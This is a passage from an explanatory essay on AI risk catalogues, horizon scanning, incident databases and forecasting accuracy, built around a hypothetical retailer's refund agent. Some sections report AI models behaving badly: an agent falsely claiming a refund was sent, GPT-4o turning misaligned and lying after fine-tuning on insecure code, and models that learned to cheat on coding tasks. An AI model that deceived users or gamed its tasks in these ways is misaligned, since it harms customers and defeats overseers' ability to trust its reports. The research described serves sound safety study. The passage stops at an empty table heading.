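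The board has a clear way to pass on its findings. According to the UN's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026), staff presented the results of the 2025 exercise to the UN's Senior Management Group that April. But the programme's targets for scanning were to publish a scan internally, consult 20 experts and send nine policy briefs to UN representatives in individual countries. Staff could meet all three targets without anybody changing a decision. The programme also had trouble securing lasting funding, which matters because scanning needs to be repeated every year.

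In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board also began a short brief on AI deception, which it published in March 2026. The brief defines deception as an AI system misleading people or other agents about what it knows, intends or can do, and distinguishes it from ordinary mistakes. Researchers had already been writing about AI deception for several years, so the brief is useful for its definition, which gives officials something to look for. If the refund agent tells a customer that it has sent the money when it hasn't, for example, staff could check whether it had already received an error message from the payment system. If it had, a simple mistake is less likely.

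### The OECD's ten priority risks

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, set up an Expert Group on AI Futures in 2023. The *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) sets out a plan to list possible risks and benefits, choose priorities, write scenarios and then make recommendations to governments.

The OECD (2024) describes how the group chose its priorities. Research by OECD staff and suggestions from members produced 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions. Members scored each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for "actionability", meaning how much difference a group of like-minded governments could make. The staff plotted the two scores against each other and calculated the variance for each item to show where members disagreed.

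To prepare the first scenarios, the staff drew on items in the top fifth for importance that were also in the top half for actionability. This seems a mistake for an exercise about the future, because it could exclude a severe risk that governments don't yet know how to reduce, even though that risk may most need early work. Members did ask the OECD to make clear that low actionability does not mean low priority.

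By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members and had counted 38 risks. The OECD (2024) also began a separate forecasting exercise and planned to compare experts' probabilities with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record. One member suggested writing scenarios about "mediocre futures", in which a few AI abilities improve a lot while old faults such as made-up answers remain. Such a scenario would suit a retailer better than one about superintelligence.

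The group's final report, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), reduced the list to ten priority risks. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* explains each of them:

- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation and disinformation
- races between developers that put speed before safety
- AI systems with objectives that don't match human intentions
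- excessive concentration of power
- incidents and disasters in critical systems
- invasive surveillance
- governments that can't keep up with the technology
- opaque systems that nobody can hold to account
- worsening inequality

The OECD describes all ten as present-day risks, and each closely matches one of the 24 headings in the MIT repository. The exercise therefore gave governments priorities among known risks, but it found little that a catalogue would have missed. Some members had noticed this problem at an early meeting, observing that people favour familiar ideas and find it hard to think beyond them.

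The OECD (2025) reports that the expert group's scenarios were a key input to a meeting on AI governance held by its Global Strategy Group. The experts then studied a few priorities in detail.

### Who should scan for AI risks?

A panel that meets a few times a year will miss developments in between. In a statement accompanying the final text of the EU code in July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter proposed that the European Commission have a foresight unit, with permanent staff who have a strong record of technical work on frontier AI. They argued that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, seemed to lack the capacity to follow trends at the frontier. They praised its staff but said there were too few of them, with one urgent deadline after another, so it was "nobody's job" to follow new developments and think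 about what they meant for the office.

A foresight unit could warn officials well before a regulatory threshold stops picking out the most advanced models, and the same statement contains a good example. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. That threshold covered a handful of models when the law passed, but the drafters, who had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies, cited estimates that it would cover hundreds of models within a few years.

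The main difficulty is staffing. The drafters also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and they described the market for experts as extremely tight. Every specialist in the foresight unit would be one fewer for enforcement. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts who can alert the AI Office to suspected risks. That helps, but outside experts with other jobs are less likely to notice an early sign than someone who looks every day. A unit of three or four people seems a reasonable compromise, as long as their managers don't move them to urgent cases whenever a deadline approaches.

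The UK AI Security Institute already does some of this work by testing leading models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results. This resembles issue-centred scanning, since staff measure changes in abilities they have already decided to test. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a list of five priority threats in September 2026. According to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*, they are cyberattacks, democratic instability, misaligned AI, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. All five were already familiar, so the list is more useful for planning research than for spotting new threats.

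### Where scanning can go wrong

Most signals lead nowhere, and critics worry that scanners will waste people's time or teach them to ignore warnings. For example, suppose 10 signals in 1,000 matter, and a first filter keeps 80% of those and 10% of the rest. That leaves 8 real signals and 99 false ones. If a second, independent check works equally well, about 6 real signals and 10 false ones remain. A manager could read 16 short notes, but the two filters have also discarded almost 4 of the 10 signals that mattered, so the retailer should keep its rejected cards and look through them again every few months.

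Defenders reply that scanning should be judged by how well it prepares people. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) makes this argument, citing feared unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which countries partly averted through international agreements. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm will look like a false alarm afterwards. This is a fair point, but it could excuse almost any bad scan. Sutherland and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether listing an issue affected what happened next. Scans would be easier to check if scanners wrote down, for each signal, what they would expect to see within a year if it were real.

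Another objection is that scanners prefer novelty to importance. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, a score of 1 could mean that an issue was well known, or that it was obscure and unlikely to do much harm. A famous threat to thousands of species could therefore get the same score as a trivial one. The six issues that the organisers removed from the 2026 scan concerned changes in funding that were already happening and could greatly harm conservation. Sutherland and colleagues explain that widely discussed issues do not meet their criteria. This rule makes sense if somebody else is dealing with the known problems. The retailer should score novelty and impact separately, and send any signal with high impact but low novelty straight to its risk register.

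Vague findings are a more practical problem. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* points out that a broad issue such as "regulation of bioengineering" includes many narrower ones and so typically scores higher than a specific issue. Panels that don't correct for this will tend to end up with headings that nobody can disagree with or act on. The scan's organisers wanted all issues framed at a similar level of detail. For a company, a good test is whether the scanner can name a source, an event and a consequence. The entry about unlimited claims passes this test, but "AI agents will transform retail" is too vague.

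Even a specific warning achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. Some managers received forecasts of the 1973 oil crisis, but their companies were still unprepared. The Australian system avoided this problem because the government that received the warning about oysters could change its own import rules. The payments manager can likewise limit claims without asking another department. If she leaves the company, someone else has to take over the entry and keep counting the chats.

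## Do the lists match the harms that occur?

The retailer filled its register from a checklist, research papers, an expert panel and a scanner's cards. It can test the register by comparing it with the harms that have occurred. Defenders of catalogues expect a good match, arguing that headings such as "fraud" and "lack of robustness" are broad enough to cover nearly everything that happens. In their view, the usual mistake is failing to consult the list. Critics reply that lists reflect what their authors study. A researcher who specialises in biased hiring software will write about bias, even in a year when many criminals are cloning voices.

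Both sides could be right, because a list can have a heading for every harm and still give most of its space to uncommon ones. Checking whether a list matches the harms that occur requires a record of those harms.

### Three public records of AI harm

Volunteers and editors submit news articles, court filings and other public documents to the AI Incident Database, which is run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Editors then decide which of them describe an incident. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and adequate evidence. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much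 the same way without the AI. They file a paper about a theoretical attack on a model as an "issue" rather than an incident.

In the AI Incident Database, several articles about one event count as a single incident. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). By mid-November its incident numbers had reached 1,828, although the true count may be slightly lower because editors retire duplicates.

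The OECD uses software instead. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily search of a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. An incident must have caused harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard could plausibly lead to such harm.

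In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times the size of the AI Incident Database. This total is not a count of harms. The hazards for 2 December included Elon Musk's warnings about human extinction and a talk on deepfakes that the Greek prime minister gave to students. The monitor's software also tends to treat articles that appear more than four days after an event as a new event, so a long-running story can count more than once.

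The third record is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), which accepts submissions from the public and reviews them by hand. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), it covers sudden disruptions, losses, emergencies or crises that become public and cause or could cause harm.

These definitions affect which cases a researcher counts. The next table shows how editors at the AI Incident Database and software at the OECD would probably treat five versions of the forged manager's note.

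| What happens | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays, and a newspaper reports it | Incident | Incident |
| A bank clerk stops the payment, and a newspaper reports it | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| The agent's own refund cap blocks the payment, and a newspaper reports it | Usually left out | Hazard |
| A researcher describes the trick, but nobody tries it | Issue | Hazard, if the press covers it |
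| The retailer loses the money and tells nobody | Absent | Absent |

### Near misses

The third row shows a rule that limits what risk analysts can learn from the AI Incident Database. Atherton and McGregor count a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. An event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The rule makes sense for a record of harms, which would otherwise fill up with routine blocked requests, but it leaves out blocked attempts that are useful for finding sources of risk. For example, a trick that fails against one shop's refund cap can work at a shop with no cap.

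Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing this with AI. A company has little reason to publicly report an attack that nearly worked. MITRE is developing a confidential repository, which could help if companies trust it.

The retailer can keep its own log of refunds that staff or the payment system stopped, and people should be able to add to it by hand. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

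### Comparing developers, researchers and incidents

The most direct test of the lists is in Rao and colleagues' *AI Model Risk Catalog*. They found 37,401 mentions of risks in 461,181 model cards. Removing copies and near-duplicates left 2,863 different risks.

They then compared the developers' risks with the 967 risks in the MIT repository at the time and with the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025. The next table shows how the risks or incidents from each source are spread across the seven MIT domains.

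| Domain | Developers | Researchers (MIT repository) | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40% together with system safety | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | (included above) | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
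| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The developers' column counts all 37,401 mentions, so a warning that hundreds of people copied from one card counts hundreds of times.

Malicious use and misinformation together account for 35% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that this is the largest share and that both lists neglect the two domains. It is the largest only because it combines them, since discrimination and system failures each account for more incidents than malicious use or misinformation alone. Both domains do have a bigger share of the incidents than of either list, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms are hard to foresee because they depend on what people decide to do with a model.

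Socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up 18% of researchers' entries but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues call this emphasis forward-looking, since such harms develop slowly and rarely make the news. That may be true, but when a harm's share of entries is smaller than its share of incidents, they call it a blind spot. The percentages alone can't show whether either interpretation is right.

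The comparison also has a measurement problem, because GPT-4o sorted the incidents and people sorted the MIT entries. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the MIT entries, it placed 32 under malicious use and 26 under misinformation that the human coders had put in other categories. Each group is about 3% of the repository. The gap between researchers and incidents is five percentage points for malicious use and seven for misinformation, so the difference in sorting could explain a good part of it. It can't explain the developers' 18-point gap on malicious use.

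The study is therefore fairly good evidence that developers write too little about misuse, and weaker evidence that researchers do. It doesn't show that either group's list omits misuse. The retailer's checklist needs only one line on fraud, and that line is there whether fraud makes up 4% or 40% of the entries.

An entry on a list may still be too vague to help. One developer's entry for a model that makes videos reads "outputs realistic faces". Criminals could use such a model for deepfake scams, but the entry doesn't describe who might harm whom, or how. Rao and colleagues want every entry to describe the situation in which harm could occur, which would make it much easier to check an entry against an incident.

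### What 499 generative AI incidents add

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether lists leave anything out. It covers all 499 incidents involving generative AI in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two of the researchers read each case and recorded who was harmed, what kind of harm it was and what had failed. They started with categories from earlier lists and added new ones when a case didn't fit.

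Only one of the 41 types of harm they ended up with was new. They called it "overburdening ecosystems", meaning that AI-generated material swamps a place meant for human work. Several magazines, for example, closed their online submission forms because editors could not keep up with poor AI-written stories. Finding only one new type is good evidence for the defenders, although broad categories make matches easier to find and less useful.

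The earlier lists covered causes less well than harms. Li and colleagues started from a published list of AI system failures that covered only engineering faults, and had to add categories for the ways people use a system. Use-related failures were the most common, appearing in 301 of the 499 incidents, compared with 118 for development and testing, 112 for design and nine for release. Malicious use alone appeared in 198. A company using the engineering list to look for sources of risk would have missed the most common one, even though its list of harms was almost complete.

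Some harms also required two failures. When lawyers filed court papers with invented citations, a model had made up the cases and a lawyer had not checked them. A list of separate risks can include both failures without showing that the harm comes from their combination.

Malicious use appears in 40% of these incidents, compared with 22% in the study by Rao and colleagues. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues left out robots, facial recognition and other older kinds of AI. They also gave many incidents more than one label. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harms were not malicious, and Li and colleagues attributed the difference to generative AI. Rao and colleagues drew on the AI Incident Database as well, so the studies support one another less than it might seem.

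The mix of incidents has kept changing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* introduces a tracker that uses language models to sort 1,600 incidents from the same database. The initiative reports that the share of incidents caused by weak capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, and that systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all incidents. The exact shares are uncertain because the initiative's staff have checked samples of the sorting but have not finished testing it systematically. Still, a catalogue that perfectly matched the incidents of 2020 would have included little about deepfakes.

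### When the record is at fault

A mismatch can also mean that the record is wrong. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Of these, 25 concerned political influence, including 14 about Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. Without that search, the category would have been less than half the size, even though the same harms would have occurred. He warns readers not to treat the categories as measures of how often harms occur.

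Journalists' choices have a similar effect. Li and colleagues expect the press to over-report deepfakes, which are sensational and easy to understand, and to under-report problems with training data or safeguards, which companies can keep private. Atherton and McGregor add that the database probably has too many cases from wealthy countries, famous companies and English-language media, and too few from inside private organisations or ordinary administration. The refund agent's refusal to pay back £3 postage charges is one such ordinary harm, and could affect thousands of customers without being reported in the press.

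Uneven reporting can badly distort the record of harms. Suppose AI causes 1,000 frauds and 1,000 unfair refusals of credit in a year. Journalists report one fraud in 10 but only one refusal in 100, because most rejected borrowers never learn that a model was at fault. The record then contains 100 frauds and 10 refusals, so fraud appears to make up 91% of these harms when it is really half. A catalogue that correctly gave the two equal space would look badly unbalanced compared with this record.

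The same arithmetic applies to the results of Rao and colleagues. Suppose malicious use really caused 17% of harms, the share that researchers give it. For it to reach 22% of incidents, journalists would need to be only about 1.4 times as likely to report a malicious case as any other, which seems quite possible. If the developers' 4% were the true share, journalists would have to be nearly seven times as likely to report malicious cases. A difference that large across all malicious cases is harder to believe, even though deepfakes attract a lot of attention. This again suggests that developers underrate misuse, while the gap between the researchers' estimate and the incident data may come from press coverage.

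Slow harms are even harder to record, because the databases are built around events. A gradual change, such as students coming to think less for themselves, doesn't happen on a particular day that the news could report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* shows no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year, but these low counts don't mean that AI has hardly any effect on jobs or electricity use.

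The databases also record only past events, so the absence of an attack with AI-enabled biological weapons is not a reason to remove that risk from a catalogue.

### Estimating how many risks are missing

An organisation can estimate how much its list leaves out before anything goes wrong. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch more fish and check what fraction is marked.

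Two teams looking for risks can do the same. Suppose team A finds 40 risks in the refund agent and team B, working separately, finds 30. They compare lists and find 20 risks in common. Team A therefore found 20 of team B's 30, or two-thirds. If team A is equally good at finding the risks that team B missed, its 40 risks are two-thirds of the total, which must be about 60:

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different risks, so about 10 remain unseen. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. The usual formula for its error gives a 95% range of about 50 to 70 risks in total, so anywhere from 0 to 20 could remain unseen.

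The calculation depends on the teams working independently. If both begin with the MIT headings and read the same reviews, they will tend to find the same risks. In the next table, the lists stay at 40 and 30 risks and only the overlap changes.

| Risks in common | Different risks found | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 25 | 45 | 48 | 3 |
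| 28 | 42 | 43 | 1 |

Shared reading makes the estimate too low because it increases the overlap between the teams' findings. As the overlap grows, the teams find fewer risks between them, yet the estimate implies that they have found almost all of them.

Even with an overlap of 20, the estimate can be too low. Suppose the agent has 100 risks, of which 60 appear in print. Both teams work only from published sources, and each finds a random selection of the 60. On average they will have 20 risks in common and estimate a total of 60, which is the correct number of published risks. The other 40 have no effect on the calculation. Two language models trained on the same websites would probably have the same problem. So would a researcher who compared the AI Incident Database with the OECD monitor, because both depend heavily on the press. The result would be closer to the number of harms that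 reach the news than to the number that occur.

The retailer can reduce this problem by giving one team the catalogue and the other only the agent and its chat logs. But if the teams are too different, with one looking only for security attacks and the other only for billing errors, their lists will share few risks and the estimate will be too high. Somebody also has to decide when two entries describe the same risk. If that person counts "forged manager's note" and "prompt injection" as different risks, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.

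The method also treats every risk as equal, so a count of ten unseen risks doesn't show whether all ten are trivial or one is a trick that costs £30,000.

### Data that would settle the dispute

A fair test would use a list fixed before the harms occur. Researchers could take the December 2025 version of the MIT repository and collect harms that happened from January 2026 onwards. After agreeing how specific a match must be, two people would look for each case's source, event and consequence in the repository, and could answer "not listed". If only five cases in 500 had no match, the defenders would have a strong argument, while a hundred would favour the critics.

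The cases would also need to come from sources other than the news. A regulator or insurer could ask a random sample of companies to share their complaints, losses and near misses in confidence. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents may supply some cases, but mainly severe ones. Researchers would also need to know how often people used each system, since 50 failures in 1,000 refunds are much worse than 50 in a million. To judge whether a list has the right emphasis, they would have to record how much damage each case caused.

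No public record comes close to this yet, but the retailer can run a small version on its own agent. Staff could audit a random sample of all refund decisions, including refusals that no customer complained about, until they find 300 wrong ones, and then look up the cause of each in the register. If the register already lists every cause, the retailer can be about 95% confident that unlisted causes account for no more than 1% of its wrong decisions. Staff would need to repeat the check whenever the agent or its customers change, and the check could easily miss a rare failure that empties the account in one night.

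## Have experts and scanners seen new risks coming?

The retailer relies on its expert panel and its scanner to identify failures that have yet to happen, so it should know how well such people have done before. Enthusiasts note that experts warned about deepfakes years before scams that used them became common. Sceptics cite AI researchers who expected a machine to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics in about 2054, 28 years later than one did.

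These examples concern different abilities. The retailer's scanner named a new source of risk when she wrote that customers might be sending AI assistants to claim refunds. If she had added that assistants would file a tenth of all claims by the end of 2027, she would have been judging when the risk would arrive. Her colleagues were judging how much the risk mattered when they gave a figure of £4,000 a month. They could all have been right about one of these things and badly wrong about the others.

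### Three old lists

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) built on a two-day workshop in Oxford the year before, where specialists in AI, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism discussed how people might misuse AI. Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that had already been demonstrated or seemed plausible within five years, and asked what an attacker could do with it to computers, to people and property, and to politics.

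Several of their warnings have proved accurate. They expected attackers to automate personalised scam messages that used to take hours of human work, imitate voices with speech synthesis, and spread convincing fake videos. All three are now familiar, and malicious use appears in 40% of the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues studied. Other warnings look less accurate so far. In one invented scenario, an assassin sends a bomb into a finance ministry inside a cleaning robot, and nothing like that seems to have happened.

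The scope of the exercise caused a bigger gap. Brundage and colleagues deliberately left out accidents and indirect effects such as unemployment, so a reader in 2018 would have found little in their work about lawyers who file invented citations or people who become attached to a chatbot, since those cases involve no attacker.

Researchers at University College London studied crimes that AI could make possible over the following 15 years. According to ZDNet's *Evil AI*, they listed 20 from academic papers, news and popular culture, and a few dozen experts discussed the threats at a two-day seminar. The experts ranked them by how much harm they could cause, how much criminals could gain, how easy they would be to carry out and how hard they would be to stop, according to *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020). Fake audio and video came first. Tailored phishing, AI-written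 fake news and the use of driverless vehicles as weapons were also in the top group, while "burglar bots" that climb in through letterboxes were near the bottom.

The experts chose well in ranking deepfakes above 19 other threats, but this shows little about whether they can name new risks. The organisers took their list from what others had already written, and newspapers had reported in 2019 that an executive at a British energy company sent about €220,000 to a fraudster who had cloned his boss's voice. Driverless vehicles have not become a common weapon, but it would be unfair to count that as a miss before 2035.

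The third list comes from conservation, where the annual scans have run long enough for their organisers to check earlier ones. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) searched the scientific literature and the news for the 15 topics from their first scan, in 2009.

| What had happened ten years later | Topics |
|---|---|
| Widespread attention and effects | 5 |
| Moderate effects | 6 |
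| Low effects | 1 |
| Had not emerged | 3 |

The five topics in the top row include microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and mobile sensors for environmental work. In total, 11 of the 15 topics (73%) went on to have at least moderate effects, which is impressive for a list meant to contain only poorly known issues. However, the people who ran the scans also did the checking, and a topic can get a lot of press coverage without changing much in nature.

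The 73% measures only how many of the panel's warnings were worth giving. To know how many developments the panel missed, somebody would have to list every new issue that affected wildlife between 2009 and 2019. If there were 40, to use an invented figure, a panel that named 11 of them found 28%. The real figure would be hard to establish because people would disagree about what counts as a separate issue. The same problem applies to the two AI lists. A retailer therefore has more reason to trust a scanner's warning about a risk than a scanner's assurance that there are no others.

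### A result that researchers didn't expect

One research team gathered better evidence on what experts fail to name by asking other researchers about a surprising result before publishing it. The team, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, called the result emergent misalignment. They found it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o (giving the finished model some extra training) on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

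They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. When a user said he was bored, it sometimes suggested taking a large dose of sleeping pills. When a user asked which historical figures to invite to dinner, it sometimes picked leading Nazis. It also lied more often. The original GPT-4o almost never behaved this way.

Some people responded on Twitter that this was obvious, a reaction the team had prepared for. In the announcement quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, Evans explained that the team had given researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Mixing the real results with others was a sensible precaution, because anyone asked to guess what happened after a model was trained on bad code would suspect that it was something strange.

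Evans later described this to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, as "a little survey", so it can't show exactly how rare it was for researchers to expect the result. He also knew of nobody who had predicted the effect from a theory or argument. The survey was a fairly easy test, because the researchers only had to recognise the result as likely when they saw it written down, whereas a panel looking for new risks would have had to think of it unprompted.

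The team found the effect by accident. Evans told AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety, that they had been studying whether models can describe their own habits. A model trained on insecure code could report that it sometimes wrote insecure code. When they asked it to score its own alignment from 0 to 100, it gave itself a low score. Betley wondered whether the score was accurate and started asking the model ordinary questions. Evans at first suspected that the training had simply broken the model, so the team spent much of their effort ruling that out. In one check, they changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and most of the bad behaviour disappeared.

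Evans was also one of the 26 people who wrote the 2018 work on malicious use, a well-known set of warnings. He was still as surprised as anybody by a new source of risk in his own laboratory.

For years, catalogues had listed the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals. They had not listed one source of that risk, which is that a small amount of narrow, bad training data can change how a model behaves everywhere. Before 2025, a retailer that fine-tuned its agent on old chats, including some in which staff had wrongly refused refunds, might have checked whether the agent refused too many refunds. It would have had no reason to check whether the agent also gave dangerous advice about kettles.

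The effect also appears outside artificial experiments. Evans told 80,000 Hours that researchers at Anthropic, using something close to the company's normal training, let a model learn to cheat on coding tasks and found that it then misbehaved in unrelated ways. Anthropic also found some unintended misalignment in models it used internally, which it had trained only to answer every request, including harmful ones.

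Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* quotes Casey Mock with approval. Mock accuses people who warn about AI of a similar failure in politics. He argues that they spent years on machines that escape control and apparently never considered what the US government would do once they had persuaded it that AI was so important. His example is the pressure that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, put on Anthropic when it resisted the use of its model for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The criticism is only partly fair, since lists of AI risks commonly include surveillance and concentrated power. But a government pressing a developer to drop its own limits is a more specific source of risk than either of those categories, and machine learning experts were probably the wrong people to ask about it.

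### When will it arrive?

The best records of timing come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months on questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with rewards for accuracy and for reasons that helped others forecast better.

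When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Four of those questions were about how well AI would do on tests: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), comprehension of long texts (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The next table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results.

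| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters but still thought each of these results less likely than not. Both groups were too optimistic about green energy, so general caution about technology doesn't explain these low forecasts. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost far more than either group had forecast.

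Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much better than educated members of the public. However, the typical individual did no better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend. Assuming no change did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. That rule is of little use to a risk manager, because someone who always predicts no change will score well in most years but give no warning when one is needed.

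The median forecast was better than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, although it still didn't beat the trend. Taking a median cancels out errors that go in different directions, but not an error that most of the panel shares, and most of this panel expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

*Introducing LEAP* describes LEAP, the institute's standing panel, which has regularly questioned more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public since June 2025. The experts come from universities, AI companies, economics and policy organisations, and the institute found few differences between these groups of experts.

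Several of LEAP's short-term forecasts went out of date almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert thought the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030, though with only 15 problems in the set, this took just five correct answers.

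In spring 2026 the panel estimated the length of the software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 3.4 hours for experts, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

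Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such predictions, including his own. Some of the largest errors were these:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
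| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a long-open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, followed by AI experts. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and he suggests that reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have worked quite well. That assessment is too kind to some of them, such as Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025. But Todd's general finding fits the tournament and the LEAP results, and it is hard to reconcile with Marcus's view that predictions of rapid progress have been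 far too bold.

Forecasters have underestimated what AI can do, but they have been better at predicting how quickly the rest of the economy changes. Most expected AI to have little visible effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Risks that depend mainly on a model's abilities, such as cyberattacks, are therefore the most likely to arrive earlier than forecast.

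Todd partly explains his own errors by saying that he had thought of a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a gain of two points, when it was a doubling. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it will reach 64% after two and a half years. Someone who sees the first two-point gain and expects two more points every six months will predict 12%. Anyone who tracks a risk could make the same mistake. A scanner looking for fraud, for example, might report "only four forged notes this month, up from two".

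### Who is right about how much it matters?

Judgements of importance are the hardest to check, because we won't know until 2100 whether a forecaster was right about human extinction. The tournament's organisers hoped to use short-term accuracy as a guide. If the people who were most accurate about the next few years also agreed about the long-term risks, that would be a reason to believe them.

The correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero. The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it below 1%. The first 38 answers give little reason to prefer either estimate.

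Forecasters as a group are often well calibrated, meaning that events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts were generally well calibrated, but the exceptions included some highly consequential areas, where they leaned consistently one way. Many of the questions were also about events only hours or days away, and forecasting those is very different from forecasting how much damage a new technology will do.

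Poor wording can spoil a survey on importance as easily as bad judgement can. The LEAP team first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that the experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress best described the world. An expert who was certain the share would be 23% would give the same answer as one who merely thought it likely. The institute corrected its wording. A retailer that asks its panel "how big will this be?" could have the same problem, so it should ask for an estimate in pounds per month.

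### One risk by date: emotional dependence on chatbots

Several people or groups have to pass on or act on a warning before it makes anyone safer. Emotional dependence on chatbots is a useful example because there is a public record of each stage.

| Date | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
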